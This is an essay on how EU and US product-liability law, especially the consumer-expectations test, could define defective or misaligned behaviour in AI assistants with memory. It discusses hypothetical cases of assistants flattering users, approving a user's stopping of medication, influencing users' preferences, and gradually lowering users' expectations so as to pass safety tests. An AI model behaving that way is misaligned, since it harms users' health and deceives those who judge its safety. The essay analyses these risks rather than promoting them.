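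A product is within the *manufacturer's control* if the manufacturer can supply software updates, directly or through another company. Its control also covers changes and added components that it makes or authorises. While it has control, it cannot use the defence that the defect arose later if the cause was its software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The European Union states in the preamble that this covers defects that arise through machine-learning algorithms.

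Article 7(2)(e) is hard to apply to an assistant that runs on the provider's computers. The assistant is still under the provider's control when B is hurt, so the moment named in the article has not arrived. The most sensible solution is to judge the assistant as it was when it gave B the answer. This fits the purpose of the rule, but the Court of Justice has not yet had a chance to confirm it.

### Must a product's weights change for it to learn?

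Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, argues that control is decisive, because a manufacturer that can still change a product can correct what it has learned. He describes three ways learning can go wrong, each with a counterpart in B's case. The system may rely on inaccurate or outdated data, such as a memory of a crisis that B recovered from long ago. It may make a bad decision by ignoring relevant information, like a navigation system that overlooks traffic when asked for the fastest route. Or it may perform a newly learned function badly, as an assistant might if it began giving medical advice after a user had relied on it for emotional support.

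He also argues that "continuous learning" in Article 7(2)(c) should be read as referring to generative AI. In his view, generative systems keep learning from their surroundings after release, while other AI systems do not change and are closer to ordinary preprogrammed software.

This classification fails because whether a system generates text doesn't determine whether it keeps learning. A language model can write fluently with weights that have not changed since its release, and some systems that generate nothing do learn from use. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes medical devices that manufacturers improve and modify using data collected during use. A device that sorts medical scans into normal and abnormal could work this way without being generative.

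Assistants with memory are a harder case, because their weights stay fixed but their behaviour towards a user changes. Article 7(2)(c) can be read to cover them, since it refers to the product, which includes the memory database and the software that selects entries, and doesn't mention weights. Izquierdo Grau's reasoning also supports this reading, because he excludes systems that "do not change their behaviour" once they are on the market. By that criterion, an assistant has learned if it treats B differently because of something it stored last month. If learning required new weights, a company could keep a detailed file on B, let it influence every answer and still say that its product never learns.

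In-context adaptation is less clear. If user C pastes in a document and asks for a summary, the assistant's answer depends on the document, but it would be odd to say that the product has acquired a new feature, just as a calculator doesn't acquire one when someone enters different numbers. The best place to draw the line may be at information that the system keeps and reuses, which would include memory and fine-tuning but exclude most of what happens within one conversation. The exact position of the line matters little, because Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including a model's tendency to give way during a conversation.

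In a separate part of his argument that would matter more to B, Izquierdo Grau doubts that the Directive covers a chatbot supplied as an online service when a user with a fever asks it for medical advice, partly because information is not a product. But the Directive does cover online software, and the European Law Institute distinguishes between information that a system only displays and information that it generates. In its example, a social media post recommends a horseradish poultice for a skin disease and gives the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that only displays the post is in the same position as a newspaper that prints bad advice. If the platform's AI writes the faulty recipe, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The assistant wrote its advice to B, so on this view the Directive applies.

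Learning also complicates the time limit on claims, which normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed period is poorly suited to a product that keeps changing, although he concedes that ten years may be enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. The period starts again after a *substantial modification*, which can result from an AI system's continuous learning. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Ordinary personalisation would rarely qualify, because the developer planned for it.

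### Approving a range of changes in advance

If the policy is the thing to judge, someone has to judge it before knowing every version that it will produce. American regulators already face this problem with medical devices. Manufacturers often want to retrain or adjust the AI in a device after release, and a full review of each change would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan* for approval along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

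- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.
- The *impact assessment* weighs their benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again for each one. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers can propose a different approach that meets the legal requirements. The FDA issued the current version, under the same title, in August 2025. The American law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a plan may cover automatic changes as well as manual ones, and changes for a single hospital or patient as well as for every device. All of them must stay within the device's intended use. A change outside the plan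 needs a new application, and so do most changes to the plan itself. The impact assessment has to consider the changes together as well as one by one, because small adjustments can add up to a large one.

A similar plan for B's assistant might allow memory to change the tone of medical answers, their examples and the reminders that accompany them, but not whether the assistant recommends seeing a doctor before stopping a drug. The protocol might require the developer to test each new release on a fixed set of invented histories, including some with a past crisis. B's bad answer would then be easier to classify. If it fell outside the approved range, the system departed from a limit set in advance, as a faulty bicycle departs from its drawings. If it fell inside, the range was too wide, and the complaint is about the design.

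The plan would also reduce the incentive to publish vague specifications, at least if a regulator had to approve it. A developer couldn't avoid responsibility for medical advice by leaving it out of the plan, because the regulator could refuse to approve a plan that set no limits on such advice.

These devices differ greatly from a general assistant. The FDA's examples include software that analyses skin lesions, suggests ventilator settings or checks the position of a feeding tube. For many of these narrow tasks, a manufacturer can measure performance against a known correct answer. An assistant answers questions on almost any subject, and it may save a new memory several times a day, so nobody could test it after every change. An approved range would have to limit the policy, and the developer would have to test a sample of the resulting versions.

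Approval at the start may not be enough for such a system. Sharkey starts from the FDA's work on adaptive devices in considering product liability for AI, but argues that regulators should shift their emphasis from approval before release to monitoring afterwards. Lawsuits would help in the meantime, because injured people bring forward information about risks that regulators don't yet understand. The argument is strong for a personalised assistant, because many of the histories that matter will not exist until people have used it for months.

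### When a user or a business does the adapting

User C told the assistant to always support his decisions. If it now tells him that stopping his medication is a fine idea, the developer may reply that he got what he asked for. Under the Directive, this is at most a partial answer, because the developer built the system that stores such instructions and determines how much they affect its responses, and could easily foresee that users would write them. C also doesn't become the manufacturer of his own version, because that would require him to modify the product substantially, outside the developer's control, and then supply it to others or put it into use as part of a commercial activity.

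The developer can argue that C was partly to blame. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, and the European Union gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install a safety update. C can respond that asking for support is not asking for false medical information. Under European Union law, the developer cannot use its terms of service to limit or exclude this liability. If C's instruction led the assistant to harm somebody else, C's part would not reduce what the developer owed that person.

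When an assistant is fine-tuned for a business, both the developer and the business can be liable. Suppose a pharmacy chain pays the developer to fine-tune the assistant on its customer service transcripts, and the result is too permissive about customers stopping their medication. If the developer runs the training and hosts the new version, it has authorised the change and can still update the product, so the version remains within its control. If the chain offers the assistant under its own name, it counts as a manufacturer too. An injured customer can claim full compensation from either company, and the companies can then dispute how to split it.

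Perhaps neither company foresaw the problem. Domingues and colleagues found that training on narrow data can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, so transcripts about delivery times could conceivably affect advice about drugs. Ramakrishnan raises a related difficulty in American law, which arises if the developer's staff fail to monitor how customers use or fine-tune a model. He argues that if people have to do the monitoring, their failure is not a flaw in the model's design, and a negligence claim fits better than one for a defective product.

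The developer has much less control over an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Under the Directive, a business that substantially modifies such a model without the original developer's authorisation and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. Removing the model's safety limits would probably be a substantial modification, since it changes what the model does and increases the risk. However, where no product safety rule sets the threshold, a change that the original developer foresaw in its first risk assessment does not qualify. Read literally, this exception makes it harder to treat people who remove safeguards as manufacturers if the developer predicted how they would do so.

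A business that counts as the new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product it did not modify. This rule works for a bicycle with new brakes and an old frame. A model's weights do not divide neatly into parts with separate functions, so a business that had fine-tuned a model would find this hard to prove. It would have a better chance if the original model produced the same bad answer when given the same question and history.

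The Directive may not cover the original developer, because it exempts non-commercial free and open-source software. The supply becomes commercial if the developer charges for the software or asks for personal data for most purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. A company that builds the free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects even if it did not change the model.

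American law may leave a similar gap. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply to a developer that releases a model without a commercial motive, though negligence law does. He warns against closing the gap by treating every release as a sale, because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put a free model in a small public app could then be liable for dangerous answers that originated with the developer. Yet the hobbyist may be the only person who can correct the app, because the developer cannot update a copy on someone else's computer.

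## The consumer-expectations test

The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), under which a seller is liable for the harm it causes by selling "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". To be unreasonably dangerous under *comment i*, an official note to the section, the product must be dangerous to a degree "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer" who buys it "with the ordinary knowledge common to the community as to its characteristics".

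The drafters wanted to protect sellers of ordinary goods with well-known risks, such as butter, sugar and liquor. *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2020) explains that the ordinary consumer in the usual version of the test is a legal construct. An injured person therefore cannot win just by proving that he expected something safer.

### From a minimum to a narrower minimum

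The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) arose from an accident on a building site. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, and raising a load of lumber on sloping ground. When the load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a seat belt and a roll bar. The trial judge told the jurors that the design was defective only if it made the loader unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and they found for the companies he had sued.

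The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. It objected that the words "unreasonably dangerous" could protect a company whenever its product was no worse than the public expected. The court kept the consumer's expectations as a minimum and added an alternative, so that a design is defective if either of these is true:

- The product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
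- The design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The two tests place the burden of proof on different parties. If Barker relied on consumers' expectations, he had to prove that the loader fell short of them. If he relied on risks and benefits, he had to prove only that the design caused his injury, and the company then had to justify the design. The court shifted the burden because the maker has most of the evidence about whether other designs would work and what they would cost.

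The first test also often lets injured people rely on circumstantial evidence, even when the accident makes it impossible to identify the specific defect. This would matter to user B, who cannot tell whether the model's weights, a memory entry or the adaptation policy produced the bad answer.

Sixteen years later, the Supreme Court of California narrowed the first test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Another car had skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro. One of its wheels broke loose and collapsed backwards, the floor beneath the pedals crumpled, and Soule fractured both ankles. She blamed the car's design and a weak weld, while General Motors blamed the force of the collision. The trial judge explained both *Barker* tests to the jurors, who awarded her $1.65 million.

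The Supreme Court of California held that the judge should not have given the jury the consumer-expectations test, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision at a disputed speed. The court still upheld the award, because the trial had focused almost entirely on expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits, and the jurors had very probably relied on that evidence.

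Since *Soule*, California courts have used the test only where "the everyday experience of the product's users permits a conclusion" that the design fell below minimum assumptions about safety. In such a case, the maker cannot defend itself with expert evidence about the merits of the design. Neither side can generally call experts to tell jurors what an ordinary consumer would expect, since the jurors are supposed to know already.

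General Motors asked the court to rule out the test for every complex product. The court refused, because people can have ordinary expectations of a complex machine. In an earlier case, a sharp turn threw a bus passenger from her seat, and she complained that there was no grab bar within reach. Photographs of the bus's interior were enough evidence of the design, because jurors know what it is like to ride a bus.

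Few American states still use the original test alone. Clune counts seven in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024), though many others use a modified version or allow the test in some cases.

### The argument from reliance

These judgments were about machinery and cars, but they suggest an argument for using the test to define misaligned behaviour. It has three premises:

1. People rely on what a system appears to be.
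2. They cannot inspect the system to find out whether it really is what it appears to be.
3. Disappointing someone's justified reliance wrongs that person.

If all three are true, an assistant wrongs its users when it is less safe than ordinary users justifiably expect, whatever its developer intended. It would then be reasonable to call its behaviour misaligned.

The first two premises have some support in the case law. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California said that consumers "govern their own conduct by these expectations". In *Barker*, it repeated an older rule that makers are liable because they know people will use their products without inspecting them for defects. Both points apply to AI assistants. People treat an assistant as a knowledgeable adviser because its replies read like an adviser's, and they usually cannot see which memory entries went into an answer.

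#### People may not expect anything definite

Someone can rely on a product without a definite idea of how safe it should be. Masterman and Viscusi point out that a car has about 30,000 parts, but its buyer has at most a few general beliefs about its safety. If one part fails, jurors have to turn those beliefs into a specific expectation that nobody ever held about that part. They write that in practice this nearly always leads to a finding against the maker. Similarly, someone who trusts an assistant has no opinion on how much a note saying that the user "likes encouragement" should affect a medical answer.

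But people can be sure a result is wrong without knowing anything about the parts. In a California case from 1985, a dockboard, the plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart and injured a worker. The appeal court thought even a juror who knew nothing about dockboards might reasonably conclude, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." The first premise is therefore fairly safe for results that almost everyone would reject, but much weaker for the details of how a system should work.

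#### Some dangers are obvious

Under comment i, a danger that ordinary consumers already expect does not make a product unreasonably dangerous. Masterman and Viscusi describe a worker who injured his hand when he reached into a 200-ton industrial press to clear debris. The court found that the press was not unreasonably dangerous, because the risk was so obvious.

This rule is awkward for AI because, if everybody learns that assistants flatter their users, the ordinary user will expect flattery and a flattering assistant will pass the test. Warnings can have a similar effect. After a baby in a walker pulled down a tea kettle and was burned, a Washington court held that the warnings on the walker had sufficiently informed ordinary consumers of the danger.

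In 1972, California's judges held that a jury could find a lawn mower defective because of an unguarded hole, even though the hole was obvious. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California explained that "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" should not reduce the maker's responsibility. Clune reports that almost every state has now abandoned the rule that an obvious danger automatically defeats a claim. These changes help injured people by limiting the role of expectations, but they don't show how flattery could fall short of the expectations of someone who expected it.

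A better reply is that a user can know about a general tendency without recognising it in a particular answer. The worker could see the press, but User B, who may know that assistants flatter people, sees only a kind and confident paragraph that would look much the same if the advice were sound. The second premise still holds for failures like this one, where the user knows about the risk but cannot tell when it has materialised.

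#### Expectations can be too high or too low

The third premise depends heavily on the word "justified". In a case discussed in *Soule*, a woman's belief that her breast implants would last a lifetime without leaking did not set the standard. Her own surgeon and another expert testified that some failures were to be expected, and the appeal court upheld a finding that the implants were not defective.

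Low expectations are a more serious problem, because users who expect little are not disappointed and so don't complain. Suppose people expect 5 in 100 of an assistant's answers about medication to be dangerous, and the true figure is 3 in 100. The assistant passes the test because it does better than people expect, even if a cheap change could reduce the figure to 1 in 1,000.

An economic model by Masterman and Viscusi explains why a company might not make that change. Customers decide what to buy based on the risk they expect, so making a product safer than they expect costs money without attracting more customers. Under the consumer-expectations test, the company also owes no compensation once it has met their expectations. Extremely high expectations also have a limited effect in the model, because at some point the company saves money by ignoring them, making the product only as safe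 as is worth the cost, and compensating the people it injures.

One way to correct both errors is to count an expectation as justified only if a person who knew what safety was possible, and at what cost, would hold it. But that person would have to compare risks with benefits, as the risk-utility test already requires. Clune cites scholars who think the two tests then become indistinguishable. The reliance argument is more convincing as a case for a minimum standard, which is also how the court used expectations in *Barker*. Behaviour is misaligned if it falls below what people can plainly count on, though it may still be bad even when it meets their expectations.

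### Vagueness and users who disagree

Even a minimum standard has to be clear enough to apply. Masterman and Viscusi complain that the phrase "reasonable consumer expectations" gives jurors little guidance and leaves companies unsure what is required. A company that cannot tell which of two levels of safety consumers expect will usually choose the riskier one because it is cheaper, unless the chance of paying damages is high enough. Similarly, if some consumers expect perfect safety and others accept a reasonable amount of risk, the verdict may depend on which of them serve on the jury.

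An assistant's users are likely to disagree at least as much about what to expect from it. One may treat it as a toy and another as a substitute for a doctor, but the developer sells both the same product.

Masterman and Viscusi propose a narrower rule, the *specific consumer expectations test*, which depends on the direction of a change in risk and not on its exact size. Let *p*₀ be the risk of some harm without the product, *p*ₑ the risk that consumers expect with it, and *p* the actual risk with it. Under the ordinary test, the product is defective if *p* > *p*ₑ. Under the narrower test, it is defective if

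*p*ₑ < *p*₀ < *p*

A product fails this test if consumers expected it to reduce a risk and it increased that risk instead, as when an airbag sprays the driver with shrapnel. Jurors need to find only that consumers bought the airbag for protection; they do not have to estimate how safe consumers thought it was. Where consumers have no such specific expectation, courts would use the risk-utility test.

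Masterman and Viscusi tested whether people care about this distinction by asking 128 students to choose fines for companies that had made faulty car parts. If the fault made a part do the opposite of its job, the average fine was $4,420, compared with $2,711 for other faults. When the students chose parts to buy and knew the risks in advance, they avoided both types of fault about equally. This suggests that they were punishing companies for letting people down, which supports the third premise of the reliance argument.

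The comparison is imperfect because the faults also differed in other ways. An exploding airbag sounds worse than a faulty dashboard light, even though the students read that each would cost the driver the same amount. But fines also differed significantly between two faults that were not dangerous, air conditioning that blew hot air and air conditioning that smelled bad, so danger cannot be the whole explanation.

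The narrower test suits some questions to an assistant well. People usually ask about medication because they want to avoid a mistake. If B would have kept taking the drug if they hadn't asked, but stopped because of the answer, the assistant increased the risk that B was trying to reduce. However, it is difficult to establish what B would have done otherwise. The developer might also deny that it offered the assistant as a source of medical advice.

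### In defence of the test

Clune thinks critics of the ordinary test criticise an exaggerated version of it. Jurors deal with unfamiliar technical evidence in many kinds of trial, and she cites research in which their awards were similar to judges' awards. Several states also let experts help. In a Nevada case about a car rollover, the state's supreme court let jurors use expert evidence about the roof to decide how much protection a reasonable consumer would expect. In Connecticut, if everyday experience is not enough, jurors weigh a design's risks and benefits to decide what an informed consumer would expect.

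Critics reply that this is the risk-utility test under another name. Clune disagrees, because jurors consider the evidence from the consumer's point of view, not the manufacturer's. She also worries that some people with good claims may never get to court in states where an injured person must prove that a safer design was possible, because hiring an expert to do so can add more than $25,000 to the cost of a case. She wants every state to offer both tests.

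The point about cost is a good reason to keep the test in court, but it has little bearing on what "misaligned" should mean. The point about perspective is more useful to AI evaluators, who could tell a panel of ordinary people how the memory system works and what the drug does, then ask what the panel members would count on if they were the user.

However, the informed consumer is hard to reconcile with another part of Clune's defence. She describes consumers' expectations as an objective question of fact, not an opinion about how a product ought to behave. Yet she accepts that the reasonable consumer, who has an expert's knowledge of the risks and alternatives, is hypothetical and may not exist. A panel's answers would be informed judgements about what people should be able to expect. Such judgements would be useful, but the reliance argument was about what actual users count on, and most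 of them have never heard an expert explain their assistant.

### Is conversation a matter of ordinary experience?

No court in these cases considered a machine that gives advice. If B's case went to trial under the rule in *Soule*, the judge would have to decide whether everyday experience was enough to assess B's claim. That probably depends on what B complains about.

The test seems to apply if the complaint is about the advice itself. Almost everyone has asked for advice and has some idea of what a careful adviser does. A careful adviser would ask which medicine you are taking before telling you that it is fine to stop. Jurors could read the conversation and see for themselves whether the AI system did so, much as the jurors in the bus case could look at the photographs.

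A complaint about the memory system is more like the one about the Camaro's wheel bracket. Users do not know how the system selects entries or how strongly an entry affects the model. Few would guess that a profile can have less influence when a long technical conversation separates it from the question, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Jurors cannot judge from everyday experience whether the system should have retrieved the note about encouragement, or what the model should have done with it.

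A developer could object that experience of human advisers is irrelevant, because the rule in *Soule* concerns the experience of the product's own users, who know that AI assistants make mistakes. The objection is reasonable where the question is obscure and people have little idea what an assistant can do. It is less convincing in B's case, where the assistant approved of stopping a drug it could not identify. Anyone can see why that is careless without knowing about AI.

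People may also expect a doctor or friend who remembers that they once had a crisis to be more careful with them, or at least not less. This expectation is about the direction of memory's effect, like the expectations in Masterman and Viscusi's narrower test, so users could hold it without understanding how an assistant's memory works. An assistant that gave B worse advice than A because it remembered more about B would violate it. That most users think this way is a guess, but a survey could check it.

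### Verdicts for users A and B

Suppose the relevant person is an ordinary user of the assistant, not someone with B's history. The table applies the test to several answers that A and B might receive when they ask whether to stop their medication.

| The assistant's answer | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is fine if you feel well | Fails | Fails |
| Speak to a doctor or pharmacist before you stop | Passes | Passes, even if the wording is gentler |
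| Mention it to your doctor at your next appointment, and keep taking it until then | Passes | No clear verdict |
| Speak to a doctor first, with no mention that stopping suddenly can be dangerous | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |

The first answer fails for both users, and an evaluator can identify the failure from the conversation alone, without knowing B's past. But this means the test is clearest when personal history makes no difference to the verdict, because the answer would be bad for anybody.

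The third answer is harder to judge. It is sensible advice for A but may not be cautious enough for B. The assistant has information about a psychiatric crisis, and B's question may be a sign that something is wrong. Some people would expect the assistant to ask how B is feeling or suggest calling the doctor today. Others would find that intrusive, since B said only that they feel well. If ordinary users share no minimum expectation here, the test cannot show whether the answer is defective.

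The fourth answer leaves out a warning about stopping the drug suddenly, which might be important. The danger depends on the drug, which neither user has named, and most people would need an expert to tell them which drugs carry that risk. The assistant may also have left out the warning so as not to alarm B. People disagree about how far to protect someone from worrying information after a crisis, and everyday experience with assistants does not settle the question.

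The test also does not establish what rate of dangerous answers makes a system defective. Suppose the assistant tells 3 in every 1,000 people with histories like B's that stopping is fine. Each of those three answers fails the test, but this does not mean that the whole system fails. Ordinary users know that assistants sometimes make mistakes, yet few expect to receive the dangerous answer themselves. Masterman and Viscusi notice the same problem with products in general. Because people do not foresee that a defect will injure them, almost every such injury is contrary to their expectations. Users cannot tell from everyday experience whether 3 in 1,000 is too many.

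## Whose expectations set the baseline

American courts developed the consumer-expectations test for goods that every buyer received in much the same form, so it rarely mattered which buyer they had in mind. It matters a great deal for a personalised assistant, especially for user C, who told the assistant to always support his decisions. Suppose C feels well and asks whether to stop taking his medication, and the assistant replies that stopping is a good decision and that he knows his own body best. Whether this answer is defective depends on whose expectations count, and there are six plausible candidates.

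### The ordinary user

The most obvious baseline is what the *ordinary user of the product as sold* would expect, meaning someone who has the same assistant but not C's history with it. Evaluators can then apply one standard to everybody and survey people to find out what it requires. An ordinary user would expect the assistant to ask which drug C takes or to send him to a doctor or pharmacist, so the supportive answer fails.

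Ordinary users can also have expectations about an assistant's memory. Most would presumably think that an assistant with a record of someone's peanut allergy should not suggest peanut sauce. But they have no expectations about conditions they have never heard of. People with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, must strictly limit protein. If a woman has told the assistant she has it, the assistant could harm her by suggesting a high-protein breakfast, but an ordinary user would see nothing wrong with the suggestion.

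### This user with this history

Judging the assistant by the expectations of *this user with this history* would solve that problem. The woman knows what she cannot eat and relies on the assistant to remember it. The reliance argument for the consumer-expectations test also favours this standard, because that argument is about what people actually rely on.

However, a person's expectations may be bad for that person. For example, a gambler might have discussed his roulette system with the assistant for months and always received encouragement. He would now expect more of it, so by his own standard an answer telling him to bet his savings would not be defective. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) describes a similar feedback loop in systems that recommend films or news. People can rate only what the system has shown them, so the system amplifies their existing tastes, and they behave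 more and more like their past selves. If C's instruction expresses what he expects, the supportive answer is not a defect by this standard either.

This standard also assumes that users know what is in their histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT records of 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%, so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the paper lists only English search terms and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

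Many of the entries were intimate. The researchers used GPT-4o to label them, and it labelled 52% as containing psychological information, mostly about people's wishes and goals. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. One entry recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

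The entries were mostly faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as direct statements or close paraphrases and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a system could in the same way turn one request for encouragement into a lasting preference for it. User B's entry may have come about this way.

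Dash and colleagues did not ask the participants what they expected, and ChatGPT let them read and delete their entries. The sample was small, came mainly from Europe and the United States, and included only regular users with at least 100 conversations. Even so, people who asked for so few of their memories are unlikely to know about all of them. C wrote his own instruction, but B may not know that the assistant has recorded that B likes encouragement, in which case B cannot have formed an expectation about how that record should affect medical advice. An evaluator who wants B's informed expectations would first have to show B the entries and explain what they do.

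### The user's group and the public

The expectations of a *reasonable member of the user's group* may be a good compromise between those of the ordinary user and those of the individual. People with phenylketonuria share dietary needs that most users don't have, and a panel of them could judge breakfast suggestions without studying anyone's private conversations.

But some groups have learned to expect little. People who cannot afford a doctor, like the ChatGPT user with money problems, may be grateful for any medical advice at all. If their expectations set the standard, the assistant could meet it while giving its worst answers to the people who depend on it most. Someone also has to choose the group, and that choice can change the verdict. A reasonable patient would expect a warning before stopping a drug, so C's supportive answer fails if his group is patients, but it might pass if his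 group is people who have asked for agreement.

With the *public at large* as the reference, nobody has to sort users into groups, and a developer would find it hard to shift the standard by influencing its own customers. The public would reject the supportive answer to C for the same reasons the ordinary user would. But its expectations can be too cautious for specialists. If a hospice nurse asks how to convert a morphine dose from tablets to an injection, many people would expect the assistant to refuse, but a refusal could leave her patient in pain.

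European law takes account of both the public and the group. Article 7(1) of the Directive, as published by the Council of the European Union, makes a product defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. Under Recital 30, the assessment has to be an objective analysis of what the public at large is entitled to expect, not any particular person, so "a person" does not mean the injured person. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, had the words "the public at large" in the article itself.

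Article 7(2)(h) requires courts to consider the specific needs of the group of users the product is intended for, so the European Law Institute describes the objective standard as incomplete. A product for children, elderly people or another vulnerable group has to be safer than one for the average person. Luzak (2020), in *A Broken Notion*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice had already used patients as the reference group for medical products under the 1985 directive.

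Article 7(2)(h) refers to the "needs" of a group of users. People who cannot afford a doctor may expect less from an assistant than other users do, but they need at least as much protection. On a natural reading, the provision can therefore raise the baseline for them but not lower it.

The word "intended" is harder to apply, because developers offer a general assistant to almost everyone. A developer might argue that it never intended the product for people in a psychiatric crisis. B could reply that the assistant recorded the crisis and tailored its answers to it, so in practice the developer built a product for people like B. The Directive also covers reasonably foreseeable use, which under Recital 31 includes the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children.

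Recital 31 limits what a developer can achieve with warnings. A court considers how the developer presents a product, including its labels and instructions, so a warning can affect what people are entitled to expect. But a developer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". If the assistant had told C, when he gave his instruction, that it would now support him even when he was wrong, that notice would not have made the supportive answer safe.

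National courts will have to decide what this requires in each case. The European Law Institute asks, for example, whether the public, or a chatbot's intended users, are entitled to expect that it will not encourage suicide. That case seems easy, while C's is a little harder because the assistant only agreed with an idea he had raised himself. The public would still be entitled to expect an assistant not to approve of stopping a drug it could not identify.

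### People who never used the assistant

*Affected people who are not users* also have a claim to be considered. Under Article 5(1), any natural person who suffers damage that the Directive covers can seek compensation, whether or not they used the product. If C's drug prevents epileptic seizures and he drives to work, other people on the road have a stake in the assistant's answer, even though they gave it no instructions and gain nothing from its being agreeable.

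The supportive answer fails their expectations if C's stopping the drug could endanger them. If C is the only person at risk, they have little reason to object. The assistant didn't know which drug C was taking, so it couldn't tell whether anyone else was at risk.

Yet some people's expectations should not count. A woman might ask the assistant how to leave a violent husband safely. The answer affects him, and he would expect the assistant to refuse or to tell him about her plans. An evaluator who includes affected people other than the user therefore has to judge which interests deserve protection, and can't make that judgment by surveying what those people expect.

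### The same user, earlier or on reflection

The remaining candidate is the *same user before adaptation or on reflection*. This baseline uses the person's own standards but is meant to exclude the system's influence on them. Before C gave his instruction, he was in much the same position as user A and would probably have expected the cautious answer that A received, so the supportive answer fails by this standard.

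But an earlier self is not always a better judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a simplified version of their notation, *θ* is a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R*(*a*, *θ*) is the value a person in that state gives to an action *a* by the AI system. The system's actions can change *θ*.

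In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Suppose an evaluator scores each action by Bob's state of mind at that moment and sums *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ) over all steps *t*. The first showing of conspiracy content scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for showing him none. A system that maximises this total over more than two steps will therefore convert him.

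If the evaluator always uses Bob's initial state instead, the total is the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*₀), and the system leaves him alone. But if Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule leads the system to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

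"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded the AI for influencing the person in undesirable ways or was so cautious that the AI's best action was often to do nothing. The paper concludes that there is still some reason for optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

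Asking what C would want on reflection avoids relying on the preferences he had on a particular date. If he knew what his drug did and thought calmly about it, he would almost certainly want a warning, so the supportive answer fails again. But nobody can observe what he would want on reflection, and a developer confident in its guess could justify overriding nearly any request its users make. The guess is safe for C's question, because few people want to become ill by mistake. It would be much less safe if he had asked whether to leave his job or have another child.

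### How an assistant can pass by lowering expectations

Any test based on what people actually expect has a weakness, because a product can change their expectations. The argument runs as follows:

1. An assistant's answers, and what its developer says about it, influence what users expect from it.
2. The test compares the assistant's behaviour with what users expect.
3. The assistant can therefore pass either by being safer or by leading users to expect less.
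4. If users' expectations fall gradually, the assistant's behaviour can get worse at the same pace without failing the test.
5. So the assistant can end up behaving in a way that would have failed at the start, and still pass.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an assistant gives safe answers to 99 out of 100 questions about medication in its first month, and to one fewer each month after that. Users expect whatever they got last month and do not mind a fall of one answer in 100. If *b*ₜ is the number of safe answers in month *t*, the assistant passes whenever

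*b*ₜ ≥ *b*ₜ₋₁ − 1

The system passes every month, although after two years only 75 answers in 100 are safe. Real expectations would not follow behaviour so exactly, but the system would still pass while becoming less safe if they followed it closely enough.

Luzak gives a reason to believe the first premise. She considers labels that adapt to each shopper, for example by reading the shopper's allergies from their phone and displaying a warning. Earlier behavioural research suggests that people notice personalised information more readily, though they don't necessarily understand it better. If enough shoppers learn about a product's risks this way, the public's expectations will shift too, "one better informed consumer at a time". Companies could use such labels to mention even remote risks, and an injured person would then struggle to prove that the public had expected a safer product.

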